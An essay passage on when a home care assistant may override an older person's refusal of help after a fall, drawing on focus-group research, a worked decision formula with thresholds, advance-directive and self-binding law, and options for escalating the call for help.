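Mill complained in an 1858 newspaper article on the lunacy laws, cited by Szerletics, that asylums treated inmates' protests as "so many instances of insane delusion". An assistant that has classed the woman as confused could easily do the same and take her angry "leave me alone" as another symptom.

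But support takes time and usually requires another person. If the woman has a fresh head injury, she may have no settled view for anyone to support, and the people who could help her form one are asleep. The objection is much stronger for someone with a lifelong learning disability, whose wishes are stable and known to others. Even for the woman, though, it changes the question from what would be best for her to what she would want if she were thinking clearly. For example, someone who dreads hospital might still want her neighbour to come.

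### What older people and carers said about Louis

Sorell and Draper had argued from principle, so they then asked the people concerned. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2017) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Nine were of older people (55 participants), six of relatives and other informal carers (30) and six of professional carers (38), according to *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues). The older people were aged 62 to 95.

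The groups discussed four invented users of a Care-O-bot. Marie avoids the walking that would help her leg ulcers heal, Frank won't try an online fishing forum, and Nina is rude to the people who look after her. Louis's situation is the most similar to that of the woman on the floor.

Louis is 75, has a weak leg and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but recently he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. He spent several days in bed, and his daughters-in-law took turns to stay with him. They now want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls. Louis refuses, because he doesn't want them rushing round every time. (They also want to block his online poker.)

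In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should summon help after a fall, whatever Louis wanted, though most participants would give him time to get up first. One older person in the UK thought the robot need only report falls "when he stayed down", and a Dutch professional carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same place. Louis could choose whom the robot would contact and, within narrow limits, the delay, but he could not turn the alerts off. Participants did not agree on a time limit and spoke vaguely of the point at which he would come to harm.

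#### Where the groups differed

The three kinds of participants approached disagreements differently across the four cases. Older people looked for a compromise and tended to think the user's wishes should prevail if there was none. One French participant said about Marie, "If they say no it should be no". Relatives relied on persuasion, sometimes with a little trickery, but accepted that they might have to give in. Professional carers preferred to negotiate and conceded the least. One in the UK would have told Louis that alerts were "the bare minimum" if he wanted support to stay at home. Professionals also pointed out that they had to divide their time fairly among several clients.

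However, *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015), which uses the same focus groups, reports that some professional carers suspected the relatives of wanting to stop the poker to protect their inheritance. Some older people were more sympathetic to the relatives, since children "have to pick up the pieces afterwards".

Professionals may disagree with each other about whether to respect a refusal. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, summarise research on a robot that uses a camera to watch for falls in the bathroom. When the older person asked it to stop filming, medical staff wanted to respect the request at once, while caregivers saw the monitoring as part of their duty.

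#### How much Louis's case can show

Louis has no cognitive impairment, so the groups were endorsing overriding a capable man's refusal, which soft paternalism doesn't allow. Draper and Sorell concluded that safety may matter more than they had supposed. But participants also had two reasons that weren't about Louis's own good. His daughters-in-law had to provide days of extra care after his long lie, which makes the case similar to Grill's stunt. Some participants also thought it wrong for a robot carer to be in the room and do nothing, as if it were a person standing by, though they might feel differently about a sensor on the wall.

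Jenkins and Draper also argue that briefly limiting someone's autonomy can protect it in the longer term. This defence would apply to the woman if a call tonight prevented an injury that would have stopped her living at home, but not if the call led to a hospital stay from which she never returned home.

These findings call for some caution because the researchers did not count how many participants held each opinion, and most participants came from panels that the robot project had already set up. The researchers also designed the scenarios to bring out conflicts between values they had chosen beforehand. Louis was mainly refusing calls to his family, and he did so in advance, while sitting comfortably in a chair. The groups never discussed a person who refuses help while lying on the floor, possibly concussed.

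### A robot whose user refuses medication

Robohub's *Survey* (2016) introduced another fictional user, Annie, who refuses to take her prescribed medicine. The researchers later put the case to an online panel and kept the answers of 223 people in the United States, whose median age was 34. Respondents saw eight versions of the case and said which of 12 actions the robot could take. The versions differed in how ill Annie would become without the medicine.

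Respondents generally accepted that the robot could repeat its request, and rejected physical restraint no matter how ill Annie would become. For the three most severe conditions, most also accepted that the robot could record her refusal and tell a doctor or someone she trusted. They disagreed about whether it could tell anyone when the condition was milder. More than 75% of respondents gave the same answer for about half of the combinations of action and illness.

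This suggests that people object much less to the robot telling someone than to it using force, and that they object less when more is at stake. But the case description doesn't include whether Annie is capable of deciding for herself, and few of the respondents were near her age. Opinions may also depend on who the robot works for. In a separate Robohub poll about robots whose users ask for alcohol or junk food against medical advice, the 325 responses varied a good deal depending on who owned the robot.

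### A rule for deciding

An assistant needs something more definite than these arguments. One simple rule compares the expected benefit of an override with its expected cost:

override when q × p × H > (1 − q) × A + K

- q is the chance that the person lacks capacity for this decision.
- p is the chance that she is having an emergency.
- H is the harm that help would avert in an emergency.
- A is the wrong done by overriding a person who has capacity.
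- K is the cost of the response, such as the crew's time.

The harm averted counts on the left side only if she lacks capacity and is having an emergency. The wrong of overriding her counts on the right side only if she has capacity. The right side also includes a drawback that arises whether or not she has capacity.

The values below are illustrative. The harm that an ambulance could avert is set at 100, and everything else is relative to that. For an ambulance, A is 20 and K is 2. A call to a neighbour is less intrusive and cheaper, so A is 5 and K is 0.5, but a neighbour averts only 70% of the harm. The chance of an emergency is 25%, the estimate reached earlier for a woman who answers slowly and may have hit her head. Subtracting the costs from the benefit gives each option a score:

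- Ambulance: 25q − 20(1 − q) − 2 = 45q − 22
- Neighbour: 17.5q − 5(1 − q) − 0.5 = 22.5q − 5.5
- Accept the refusal: 0

Calling the neighbour scores above zero once q exceeds 5.5 ÷ 22.5, or about 0.24. Calling an ambulance scores higher than calling the neighbour once q exceeds 16.5 ÷ 22.5, or about 0.73. So the assistant accepts the refusal when q is below 0.24, calls the neighbour when it is between 0.24 and 0.73, and calls an ambulance when it is higher.

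If the woman answers the four capacity questions well, the chance that she lacks capacity is about 7%, even if she is acutely ill. Calling the neighbour then scores −3.9 and calling an ambulance −18.9, so the assistant accepts her refusal. If she fails the questions and the chance is 64%, calling the neighbour scores 8.9 and calling an ambulance 6.8, so the assistant calls the neighbour.

If 100 people refuse help and each has a 64% chance of lacking the capacity to decide, about 64 of them lack it, and 16 of those are having an emergency. Calling a neighbour for all 100 prevents as much harm as about 11 emergencies would cause, but overrides 36 people who were capable of deciding. At the lower threshold of 0.24, it overrides 76 capable people and prevents the harm of only about four emergencies, which is about 18 unwanted visits for each serious harm averted. Anyone who finds that too many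 should give A a higher value.

### How sturdy the rule is

Nobody has measured these values, and reasonable people would choose different ones. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Accept the refusal below | Call an ambulance above | Action at 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values as given | 0.24 | 0.73 | Neighbour |
| Chance of an emergency is 10% | 0.46 | 0.92 | Neighbour |
| Chance of an emergency is 50% | 0.14 | 0.55 | Ambulance |
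| Overriding a capable person is half as wrong | 0.15 | 0.60 | Ambulance |
| Overriding a capable person is twice as wrong | 0.38 | 0.84 | Neighbour |
| Neighbour averts only 40% of the harm | 0.37 | 0.55 | Ambulance |
| No neighbour is available | 0.49 | 0.49 | Ambulance |

At 7%, the assistant accepts the refusal in every row. At 64%, it always calls someone, but whom it calls depends on the values. The rule is therefore much better for deciding whether she needs a visitor than for choosing between a neighbour and an ambulance.

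Small errors in q can also change the action. Earlier, the estimate of q after failed answers was 21%, 64% or 75%, depending on the starting rate and the accuracy of the questions. At 21% the assistant leaves her alone, at 64% it calls the neighbour, and at 75% it calls an ambulance. A mistake close to a threshold makes little difference to the score, because the two options score almost the same there, but it may make an enormous difference to the woman if it determines whether anyone visits her.

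#### Incapacity and emergency go together

The formula multiplies q by p, which is correct only if they are independent. But in many emergencies the illness takes away the person's capacity to decide, so someone who lacks that capacity is more likely than others to be having an emergency.

The earlier rates show how much this matters. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people in the woman's position need emergency care. If 26% of those 250 lack capacity, and 2.8% of the other 750 do, that is 65 people and 21 people. So about 76% of the people who lack capacity (65 of 86) need emergency care, three times the 25% in the rule.

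Defining p as the chance of an emergency *if she lacks capacity* fixes this. With p at 76%, the thresholds fall to about 10% and 44%. The assistant would still accept the refusal at 7%, though only just, and would call an ambulance at 64%. The original thresholds suit a person whose incapacity has a long-standing cause, such as dementia, because that cause is weak evidence of whether anything is wrong tonight. They are too high for someone whose confusion began this evening.

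#### Harm to people who can decide

Because the formula multiplies the harm by q, it gives no weight to harm that a capable person suffers after refusing help. This is deliberate and follows Feinberg's principle. The risk that the retired nurse will die because she misjudged her head injury adds nothing to the left side, however high that risk is.

Someone persuaded by Grill could count part of the harm to a capable person. Suppose the chance of an emergency is 25%. If harm to a capable person counted a fifth as much as harm to someone who cannot decide, the threshold for calling the neighbour would fall from 0.24 to about 0.11. If it counted a third as much, people would lose the right to refuse a neighbour, because the assistant would call after every refusal, even from a person who certainly had capacity.

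Grill also objects that Feinberg's line makes an intervention go from clearly justified to clearly unjustified over a tiny difference in how well someone is thinking. The rule partly avoids this because the case for calling gets gradually stronger as the estimate of q rises, and only the action changes suddenly.

#### The wrong of overriding people who cannot decide

The formula also implies that overriding a person who lacks capacity does not wrong them. Disability-rights advocates would object, and so would Grill, who argues that liberty matters to young teenagers and people with dementia as well as to fully competent adults. A confused woman who is terrified of strangers also suffers when they enter her home.

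If overriding someone who cannot decide is half as wrong as overriding someone who can, the assistant would call the neighbour when the probability that the woman cannot decide is above 0.28. It would never call an ambulance, even if that probability were 1. That result is hard to accept for a possible brain bleed, and it depends on the 25% chance of an emergency. But it shows that a designer who treats overriding someone who cannot decide as no wrong at all is making a large choice, even if it doesn't look like one.

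### Should rights be weighed at all?

Many people would say that a right to refuse help should not be weighed against the benefits of helping. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do regardless of the benefits. On that view, it doesn't matter whether A is 5 or 20, because a capable adult's refusal is decisive.

The rule conflicts with this view most clearly when the probability that the woman lacks capacity is between 0.24 and 0.50, because the assistant calls the neighbour even though the woman probably has capacity. In England and Wales, a company that programmed the 0.24 threshold into its assistants would be choosing to override people whom the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes to have capacity.

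A strict side constraint against overriding capable people would prevent the assistant from overriding anyone who answers, because it never knows for certain who is capable. Some risk of violating the right to refuse is therefore unavoidable, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

A reasonable compromise is to consider her right to refuse first and the weights second. The assistant would override her refusal only if the chance of incapacity was above 50% and her answers met the earlier condition of a specific, persistent failure. It would then compare the scores to choose between calling a neighbour and calling an ambulance. In the two main cases, it would still accept the refusal at a 7% chance of incapacity and call a neighbour at 64%.

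Of 100 people who each have a 40% chance of lacking capacity, ten would both lack it and be having an emergency. Calling neighbours for all 100 would avert about as much harm as seven emergencies cause, but 60 people with capacity would get an unwanted visit. Under the gate, the assistant makes none of these calls, which spares the 60 but leaves that harm unprevented. The gate is easier to defend if the assistant doesn't have to accept the refusal as final.

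### What waiting and asking again are worth

Asking again does not override the person's refusal, and it is the mildest temporary intervention that Feinberg's formula allows. It is useful because the new answer might change the decision.

Suppose the assistant asks the woman with a 64% chance of lacking capacity a second round of questions, as informative as the first. If she fails again, that chance rises to about 90%, and calling an ambulance scores 18.5. If she passes, it falls to about 26%, and calling the neighbour scores 0.4. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average score is 11.1, compared with 8.9 for calling the neighbour at once. Asking again is therefore worth about 2.2 points, before subtracting the harm from the delay.

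That gain disappears if more than about 15% of the harm that immediate help could prevent becomes unavoidable during the wait. A ten-minute wait probably stays below that threshold if the main danger is lying on the floor for too long, which does its damage over hours. If one side of her face has dropped, a possible sign of stroke, a ten-minute wait may far exceed the threshold, and the assistant should not wait.

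Asking again helps most when the first answer leaves the decision close. It adds about 2.7 points when the chance of incapacity is 24%, but only about 0.1 when it is 7%. These figures assume the second answer provides new evidence. If she failed the first time because she couldn't hear the questions, she will fail again unless the assistant changes how it asks.

The calculation also assumes that her condition stays the same, but it may change because she takes a blood thinner. Each later check should therefore look for changes, such as new drowsiness or a failed attempt to stand. Draper and Sorell warn that a robot that never tires can wear a person down until she complies, which they call coercion. If she agrees to an ambulance only because she has been asked nine times, the assistant has still overridden her refusal.

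## Agreeing beforehand what the assistant may do

It is hard to know what the woman on the floor wants, partly because the assistant is asking her at such a bad moment. On an ordinary afternoon, it could have asked her whom to call if she fell, and what to do if she then refused help. Draper and Sorell report that the focus groups that discussed Louis also looked to agreements made before a robot arrives. An advance instruction recording such an agreement can replace the designer's guess about how much she would mind an unwanted visit, though it can't show whether she is bleeding or confused tonight.

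### What to write down

An instruction is most useful if it covers the decisions the assistant will face:

- **Whom to call first, and whom to try next.** A second name helps if the first person doesn't answer, or if the two have fallen out.
- **What the assistant may disclose.** A neighbour needs to know that she is on the bedroom floor, but probably not her medical history. An notes that older adults want control over what a device shares, particularly with healthcare providers.
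- **Which signs justify an override.** "Seems unwell" is too vague. "Can't stay awake" is something an assistant can check.
- **Which treatments she refuses,** and where she keeps the signed papers.
- **When the instruction expires.**

She could also say what matters most to her, because no list covers every emergency. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law that American states can adopt, includes a form with space for goals and values. The commission worried that people too often write detailed instructions without being well informed. An assistant could learn a good deal from a statement such as "I'd put up with a night in hospital if it meant I could go on living here."

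### Documents that already do something similar

| Instrument | What it settles | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Advance decision (England and Wales) | Refusal of a specified treatment | Binding once the person cannot decide |
| Advance statement (England and Wales) | Other wishes, such as whom to call | Not binding, but others should take it into account |
| Physician orders on life-sustaining treatment (United States) | What a crew should do, for example about resuscitation | A medical order for crews to follow |
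| Health care proxy | Who decides for the person | Normally starts when the person cannot decide |
| Self-binding directive | Care the person wants even if she later objects | Recognised in only a few places |

*Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026) explains that an advance decision in English law can only refuse treatment, although a request still counts as evidence of past wishes when others work out a person's best interests. The woman's instruction, "Call my daughter even if I object", is therefore not an advance decision. It is closer to an advance statement, which is not legally binding, according to the charity Mind's page on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*.

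A refusal of treatment has much more force. Under *MCA 2005 s26*, a valid refusal that fits the situation has the same effect as if she had made it tonight with full capacity. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must do so in a signed and witnessed document, so telling a smart speaker is not enough. But a valid refusal of resuscitation is no reason to leave her on the floor, since she can refuse chest compressions and still want somebody to help her up.

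In the United States, a clinician can turn a seriously ill patient's wishes into physician orders on life-sustaining treatment. McNeilly and colleagues say that a valid order should outrank what a relative or proxy tells an emergency crew. They add that crews may often set an advance directive aside after a suicide attempt, because people usually write these documents with natural illness or accidents in mind.

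A proxy has less power in the first few minutes than families may expect. Under the Uniform Law Commission's model act, a proxy can normally make decisions only after a court or a qualified professional finds that the person lacks capacity. The professional has to examine the person, though a video call may be enough. So even if the woman's daughter is her proxy, the assistant's estimate of the woman's capacity would not entitle the daughter to overrule her.

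### Binding oneself in advance

A self-binding directive comes closest to what the woman may need. A person uses it to ask others to treat her during a future crisis even if she refuses at the time. Psychiatrists also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be untied while the Sirens sang.

Few legal systems allow self-binding directives. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared the Netherlands, Germany, and England and Wales, and found explicit provisions only in the Netherlands. Getting legal authorisation to act on a directive there can take more than four weeks. The American model act offers states an optional self-binding clause, but only for mental health care. The Utah Code's *Advance mental health care directive* (2025), which took effect in January 2026,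 follows the model act but leaves the clause out.

Vermont goes further and allows self-binding for any kind of health care. The Vermont Statutes' *Authority and obligations of health care providers* set demanding conditions:

- The person names an agent, who accepts the role in writing.
- Her clinician confirms that she appeared to understand the benefits, risks and alternatives.
- A lawyer, ombudsman or similar person explains the clause and confirms that she appeared free from duress.
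- The clause lists the treatments she wants even over her own later objection.
- It takes effect only when two clinicians find that she lacks capacity.

No assistant could complete that last step at night. But a phone call to a daughter is much less intrusive than forced treatment, so it should not need all these safeguards.

#### Do people want such directives, and do they work?

In a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were unsure and 10% were against it (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). Of the 463 supporters who gave clear reasons, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Some opponents said that their wishes in a crisis are still valid, and one wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human".

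The 77% is probably too high for people with bipolar disorder in general. Only 5.6% of those on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The figure is also weak evidence about people who fall. The respondents were 48 on average, and most of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health, so they knew how they behave in a crisis. The woman may never have had a head injury and can only guess how she would behave after one. Someone with diabetes who has angrily refused sugar several times is in a much better position to write a self-binding instruction.

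There is less evidence on whether people and services follow the directives. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in their own *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, including seven patients with a directive and 13 professionals. Dutch law has allowed directives since 2008, but few people have completed one and services rarely act on them. In one case, hospital ward staff learned only after a week that their patient had a directive asking for immediate medication. In another, a patient's sister warned that the patient was becoming ill. Staff who had seen the patient the day before disagreed, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

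Patients in London have similar doubts about advance choice documents, which record preferences for mental health care. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one health trust had helped patients write 77 of them, but patients were sceptical that staff would find and honour them in a crisis. An assistant in the home has an advantage because it can store the instruction itself. It would still have to recognise the situation the instruction describes, which is what the Dutch staff and the sister disagreed about.

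None of this research counted how often people objected when the time came, or how many were glad afterwards that others had ignored the objection.

### When she forbids the call she agreed to

Suppose the woman agreed last year that the assistant may call her daughter if she falls. Tonight she says "don't call anyone", and then, "especially not my daughter".

The assistant should start by reminding her: "Last March you asked me to ring your daughter if you fell. Do you still want that?" This may be enough to change her mind. One person told van Melle and colleagues that a directive can persuade people to accept treatment voluntarily by reminding them what they wanted when well. If she still says no, the assistant's next step depends on whether she is able to decide.

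#### If she can decide

If a person gave the assistant permission last year to call for help but refuses tonight, her refusal replaces that permission. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person with capacity can withdraw an advance decision at any time, and need not do so in writing. Under the American model act, a later instruction revokes an earlier one where the two conflict. McNeilly and colleagues say that a patient with capacity can override even her own physician orders. If she can withdraw a refusal of resuscitation by speaking, it would be odd if she couldn't withdraw permission for a phone call the same way.

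Some people would want a stronger commitment. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that others are meant to enforce even though the patient is probably still legally competent. The woman might likewise have said, "I know I'll be too proud to accept help, so ring anyway." But tonight she may have a reason to refuse that she couldn't foresee last year, such as a daughter recovering from an operation. Most respondents in Gergel and colleagues' analysis also seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after they had lost capacity.

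If she answers the capacity questions well, the assistant should therefore not call her daughter. It can offer to call the neighbour instead, check on her again in ten minutes, and ask the next day whether she wants to change the instruction permanently.

#### If she cannot decide

Last year's permission stands, because a person needs capacity to withdraw it. But English law is less clear-cut. Under section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an advance decision also fails if the person has done "anything else clearly inconsistent" with it, and the section doesn't mention capacity here. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness, whose change of faith could cast doubt on an old refusal of blood. A change of faith is a considered change in how someone lives. If a confused protest counted in the same way, advance decisions would fail just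 when people needed them.

The instruction also partly answers the objection that overriding a person who can't decide still wrongs her, because the assistant would carry out the woman's own wish instead of somebody else's idea of what is good for her. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that the United Nations disability committee's position makes advance directives ineffective in the situations where they could help most.

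Some philosophers doubt that an earlier self may bind a later one who has changed. This worry is serious in advanced dementia, because the person may never again think as they did when they wrote the instruction. It is much weaker for a concussion, because within days or weeks the woman will probably be thinking as she did last year.

The assistant should still give some weight to her objection to her daughter. The Uniform Law Commission's model act lets people without capacity bar a particular relative from making health decisions for them, because they may have a strong sense of whom they don't trust. The assistant should call the neighbour if the neighbour can come just as quickly, and the daughter if nobody else is available.

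#### If the assistant cannot tell

An instruction is most valuable here, because the woman can choose in advance which mistake she would rather risk. Suppose the chance that she lacks capacity is 40%. Under the earlier rule, calling a neighbour scores 3.5 points more than accepting her refusal, but the assistant doesn't call because the chance is below 50%. She could lift that restriction for calls to her daughter by saying, "If you can't tell, ring her."

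Her agreement arguably also makes a mistaken call less wrong. If it halves that wrong from 5 to 2.5, and her daughter can help as much as the neighbour, the score becomes:

17.5q − 2.5(1 − q) − 0.5 = 20q − 3

The call is then worth making when q, the chance that she lacks capacity, is above 15%, down from 24%. When q is 40%, the call scores 5. When q is 7%, the estimate after good answers, the call scores −1.6, so the assistant still accepts her refusal.

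The claim that her earlier permission halves the wrong of calling can be disputed. If she can in fact decide tonight, her refusal withdraws that permission, and a call wrongs her as much as if she had never given it. However, she knew that the assistant would sometimes misjudge her, and she accepted that risk. This is a fair reason to phone someone she chose, but a weak reason to send an ambulance crew into her bedroom. English law would still presume that she can decide, so she needs an easy way to stop the call. One sensible answer to "What could happen if nobody comes?" should be enough.

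### When the agreement was never really hers

All this assumes that the woman made the instruction freely and understood it. Many settings on home devices don't meet that standard.

Relatives often set up the device. If a woman's daughter ticked "always call me" during installation, that shows what the daughter wants. The assistant can keep the phone number, but it should not treat the setting as the woman's consent until the woman has confirmed it herself, preferably when her daughter is out of the room.

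Pressure is harder to detect. A woman whose family says "it's this or a care home" may agree to anything. Her consent can still count, since people often accept conditions and she may prefer monitoring to moving. According to Ruck Keene, the Act doesn't expressly deal with undue influence on advance decisions, but he strongly suspects a court would find some way not to give effect to a decision made under such influence. In an older English judgment he quotes, the question was whether the influence led the patient "to depart from her own wishes". One respondent in Gergel and colleagues' study rejected self-binding because "my family are very controlling".

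One remedy, based on Vermont's independent explainer, could be for a nurse or pharmacist to spend ten minutes alone with her and ask which parts of the agreement she would keep if nobody had mentioned a care home. She might keep the fall alerts and drop the camera. If she would drop everything, the assistant should not treat the agreement as permission to override her, whatever the family has paid for.

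A default setting that the person never read is not consent either. On the American model form, a part that the person leaves blank has no effect, and an assistant could use the same rule. The designer still has to choose what happens when the person has given no instruction, but should not describe that choice as the person's.

The agreement remains valid if she later forgets it, and the assistant can play back a recording of her making it. But she may not have been able to make it if her memory was already failing last year. Ruck Keene points out that the Act's presumption of capacity is worded in the present tense, so it is unclear whether it covers past decisions, although the official code of practice starts from the same presumption for them. The best evidence that she was able to make the agreement is a record from that day. It should include her explaining in her own words what the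 assistant will do, that it may go ahead while she protests, and that she can change her mind.

### A sample instruction

The woman's instruction might read:

> If I fall and can't get up within ten minutes, ring my daughter. If she doesn't answer, ring next door. They have a key. You can tell them I've fallen, where I am, and that I take a blood thinner. Don't pass on anything else, and don't show them the camera. If I say no, remind me of this agreement and ask me what could happen if nobody comes. If I give you a sensible answer, do as I say and ask me again in ten minutes. If I can't or won't answer, ring my daughter anyway. If it's only her I don't want, ring next door. Ring for an ambulance, even if I say no, if I can't stay awake, if I'm getting more muddled, or if one side of me has stopped working and I don't seem to know it. I'd rather be checked at home than taken to hospital.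 I have refused resuscitation. The signed form is in the kitchen drawer, so tell the ambulance crew. This agreement lasts until 1 March. I can change or cancel it whenever I like by telling you.

The three signs that lead to an ambulance are evidence of both an emergency and a loss of capacity. A painful hip is not on the list, because she may be in great pain and still able to decide.

She should review the instruction every year and after any fall, hospital stay or new medicine that affects her thinking or bleeding. One patient told van Melle and colleagues that she had learned more about what to put in her directive each time she became ill. It would also help to rehearse. She could lie on the carpet, refuse help, and see whether she likes what happens next. If the instruction expires without a review, the assistant should tell her and keep checking on her under its ordinary rule.

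On an ordinary day, she should be able to revoke the instruction immediately by saying "cancel that", and no relative should be able to restore it. During a suspected emergency, the assistant would first ask the one question she agreed to. If she revokes the instruction while she may be confused, the assistant should record this and ask her again when she is well.

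## Calling others: whom, in what order and with what authority

The woman's instruction names her daughter, the neighbour and, for three signs, an ambulance. Most people have no such instruction, and hers doesn't cover a night when neither her daughter nor the neighbour answers. An assistant needs an order of calls that still works when the first call fails. It also needs a realistic idea of what each kind of helper can find out.

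### From asking again to forcing the door

The steps below run from the least intrusive to the most.

| Step | Typical delay | What it can establish | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and ask again | Minutes | Whether she gets up, or becomes drowsy or muddled | More questions |
| Offer a nurse line | Minutes, or hours for a call back | Whether her symptoms and medicines call for a visit | A long phone call, which may end with an ambulance |
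| Chosen contact | Minutes from next door, longer from across town | Whether she looks and sounds like herself | Some privacy, and possibly embarrassment |
| Monitoring centre | About a minute | Whatever a trained listener can hear | A subscription, and a stranger's voice in the bedroom |
| Falls response team | 45 minutes to two hours | Basic vital signs, obvious injuries, whether she can get up with lifting equipment | Strangers in her home |
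| Ambulance | Minutes for a cardiac arrest, possibly hours for an uninjured person | A proper examination, including her capacity to decide | Perhaps a night in hospital, and in the United States a bill |
| Police or fire service forcing entry | Varies widely | Little, beyond getting a crew inside | A broken door and a public scene |

Texas requires the centres in its state alarm programme to answer within 60 seconds, according to Texas HHS's *5000, Service Requirements*. Chesterfield Borough Council's *Our falls response service* gives a target of under 45 minutes, and the British Red Cross' *Telecare response* gives one to two hours. The other delays are rough guesses. An ambulance can easily be slower than a falls team for someone like the woman, because a person who is uninjured but can't get up has a lower priority than a cardiac arrest, as TSA's *Ambulance Service Information Sheet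 for Telecare Providers* explains. (TSA is the trade body for British alarm services.)

Taking these steps one at a time can lead to a long lie. Suppose the assistant waits ten minutes and asks again, spends five minutes ringing two people who don't answer, and then calls a falls team that takes 45 minutes to arrive. The woman will have been on the floor for an hour, plus however long she lay there before the sensor detected her fall. Once overriding her refusal is justified, it is probably better to ring the neighbour and the falls team at the same time, and cancel the team if the neighbour can manage.

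Ringing the same person again rarely helps. AvantGuard, an American monitoring company, reports that contacts who miss a first call are 85% less likely to answer a second. The figure is the company's own and comes from a page that discourages customers from adding steps, but TSA's *An Introductory Guide to Call Handling* (2020) also warns staff never to keep trying contacts without escalating. Acticheck, a British alarm maker, rings each family member or neighbour twice before a staffed centre takes over (*What is the Fallback Call Response Service*, 2025).

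Police are the last resort, and in England they often won't come. Under Norfolk Police's *Right Care Right Person Policy* (2026), part of a national scheme, call-takers normally redirect an alarm company's request for a welfare check to care staff, relatives or the ambulance service. The exceptions include a real and immediate risk to life, and a crime. Officers can force entry without a warrant to save "life or limb", but in *Syed v DPP* (2010) the High Court held that concern for someone's welfare was "altogether too low a test". There, somebody had answered the door and refused to let the officers in, which is close to what the woman is doing. If an ambulance crew can't get in, Norfolk normally sends the fire service, though a key safe avoids most of these problems with getting in.

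People can also lose their alarm service after repeated false alarms. Under Texas HHS's *4300, Emergency Response Services*, people lose the state service if they abuse it by setting off four false alarms that bring out an emergency crew, or 20 of any kind, within six months. A detector that gave one false alarm a week would exceed the limit of 20, with 26 in six months. One that gave a false alarm a month would reach the limit of four in four months if a crew came each time. The rule dates from a time when people pressed a button to call for help, and a case worker might not count automatic alarms as abuse.

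### When a fallen person needs an ambulance

Care staff face the same choice without medical training, so some services give them a list of red flags. The flowchart in HCPA's *Management of a person who has fallen at Home* (2026), from a care providers' association in Hertfordshire, England, directs staff to call 999, the British emergency number, if the person doesn't respond or isn't breathing. They also call 999 for any of these:

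- intense pain
- a suspected collapse
- injury to the head, neck or back
- unusual behaviour
- marked difficulty in breathing, or chest pain
- free bleeding
- loss of consciousness
- evidence of a fracture
- an abnormal stroke test, in which staff check whether the person can smile, raise both arms, speak freely and understand.

A separate rule in the chart covers people who, like the woman, take a blood thinner. If they may have hit their head, or if nobody saw them fall, staff seek immediate advice from a local service that tries to prevent needless hospital admissions. That service refers the case to 999 if necessary. It is open from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and outside those hours staff ring 111, the National Health Service advice line. Because the woman lives alone, nobody will see most of her falls, so nearly every fall would lead to a call for advice. If she has no other red flag tonight,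 staff following the chart would call a nurse line rather than an ambulance.

The chart is not quite consistent, since it already lists a head injury among the reasons to call 999. Other services are stricter. A West Midlands Ambulance Service chart, reproduced by the lifting-equipment maker Mangar Health, lists taking a blood thinner as a warning sign by itself. Under TSA's *Falls Assessment Toolkit* (2020), which starts from the cause of the fall, the next call is to 111 or 999 if the call handler isn't satisfied that the person slipped or tripped.

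An assistant could work through much of the Hertfordshire list by asking the person about pain, blackouts and breathing, and having them smile and lift both arms in front of a camera. It can't feel for a fracture or see blood under clothing. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI system using such a list reaches the same answers as a carer in the room.

A red flag shows that a person probably needs an ambulance, but not whether to send one against her wishes. HCPA asks staff to check that a 999 call fits the person's care plan and, if she has capacity, to check what she wants now. HCPA describes going against those wishes as abuse.

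### What to tell the person and the responder

The assistant should tell the woman before it calls anyone, unless even a few seconds' delay matters. A secret call would give her good reason to distrust everything the device does afterwards, and a warning gives her a last chance to explain herself. Camden Council's *Overruling a customers wishes* sets out steps for staff of a London alarm service. They first explain their concern, find out why the customer is refusing, and try to negotiate a safer plan. If that fails, they overrule the customer and explain why, what they will do instead, and how it suits the circumstances better.

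The assistant could say to the woman, "I can't tell whether you hit your head, and you take a blood thinner. I'm going to ring next door and ask them to look in. I'm not calling an ambulance. If you don't want the neighbours to come, can you tell me what could happen if nobody does?" It should then tell her who answered and how soon they expect to arrive.

An ambulance service needs much more information than the neighbour does. TSA's call-handling guide advises passing on medical notes and access details even if nobody asks, because they can change the priority of the call. SECAmb (2021), the ambulance service for south-east England, wants the caller to be beside the patient. An assistant can at least keep a line open to the room, which helps because people on the floor often can't pick up a return call (TSA, *Telecare Providers / Monitoring Centres*).

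A good message would include what the assistant doesn't know:

> This is an automated assistant. An 82-year-old woman has been on her bedroom floor since about ten to two. She takes a blood thinner. Nobody saw her fall, and I don't know whether she hit her head. She says she's fine and doesn't want help, but she also says she's in bed. Her signed form refusing resuscitation is in the kitchen drawer. Her next-door neighbour has a key. I can connect you to her now.

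That last offer may be the most useful. SECAmb's *Community Falls Policy and Procedure* (2026) includes remote consultation, in which a clinician assesses a patient by phone or video. An assistant with a screen could let a clinician talk to her without anyone entering the house. But this is untested with people who have refused help, and she might refuse to talk to the clinician too.

### Dialling directly or through a monitoring centre

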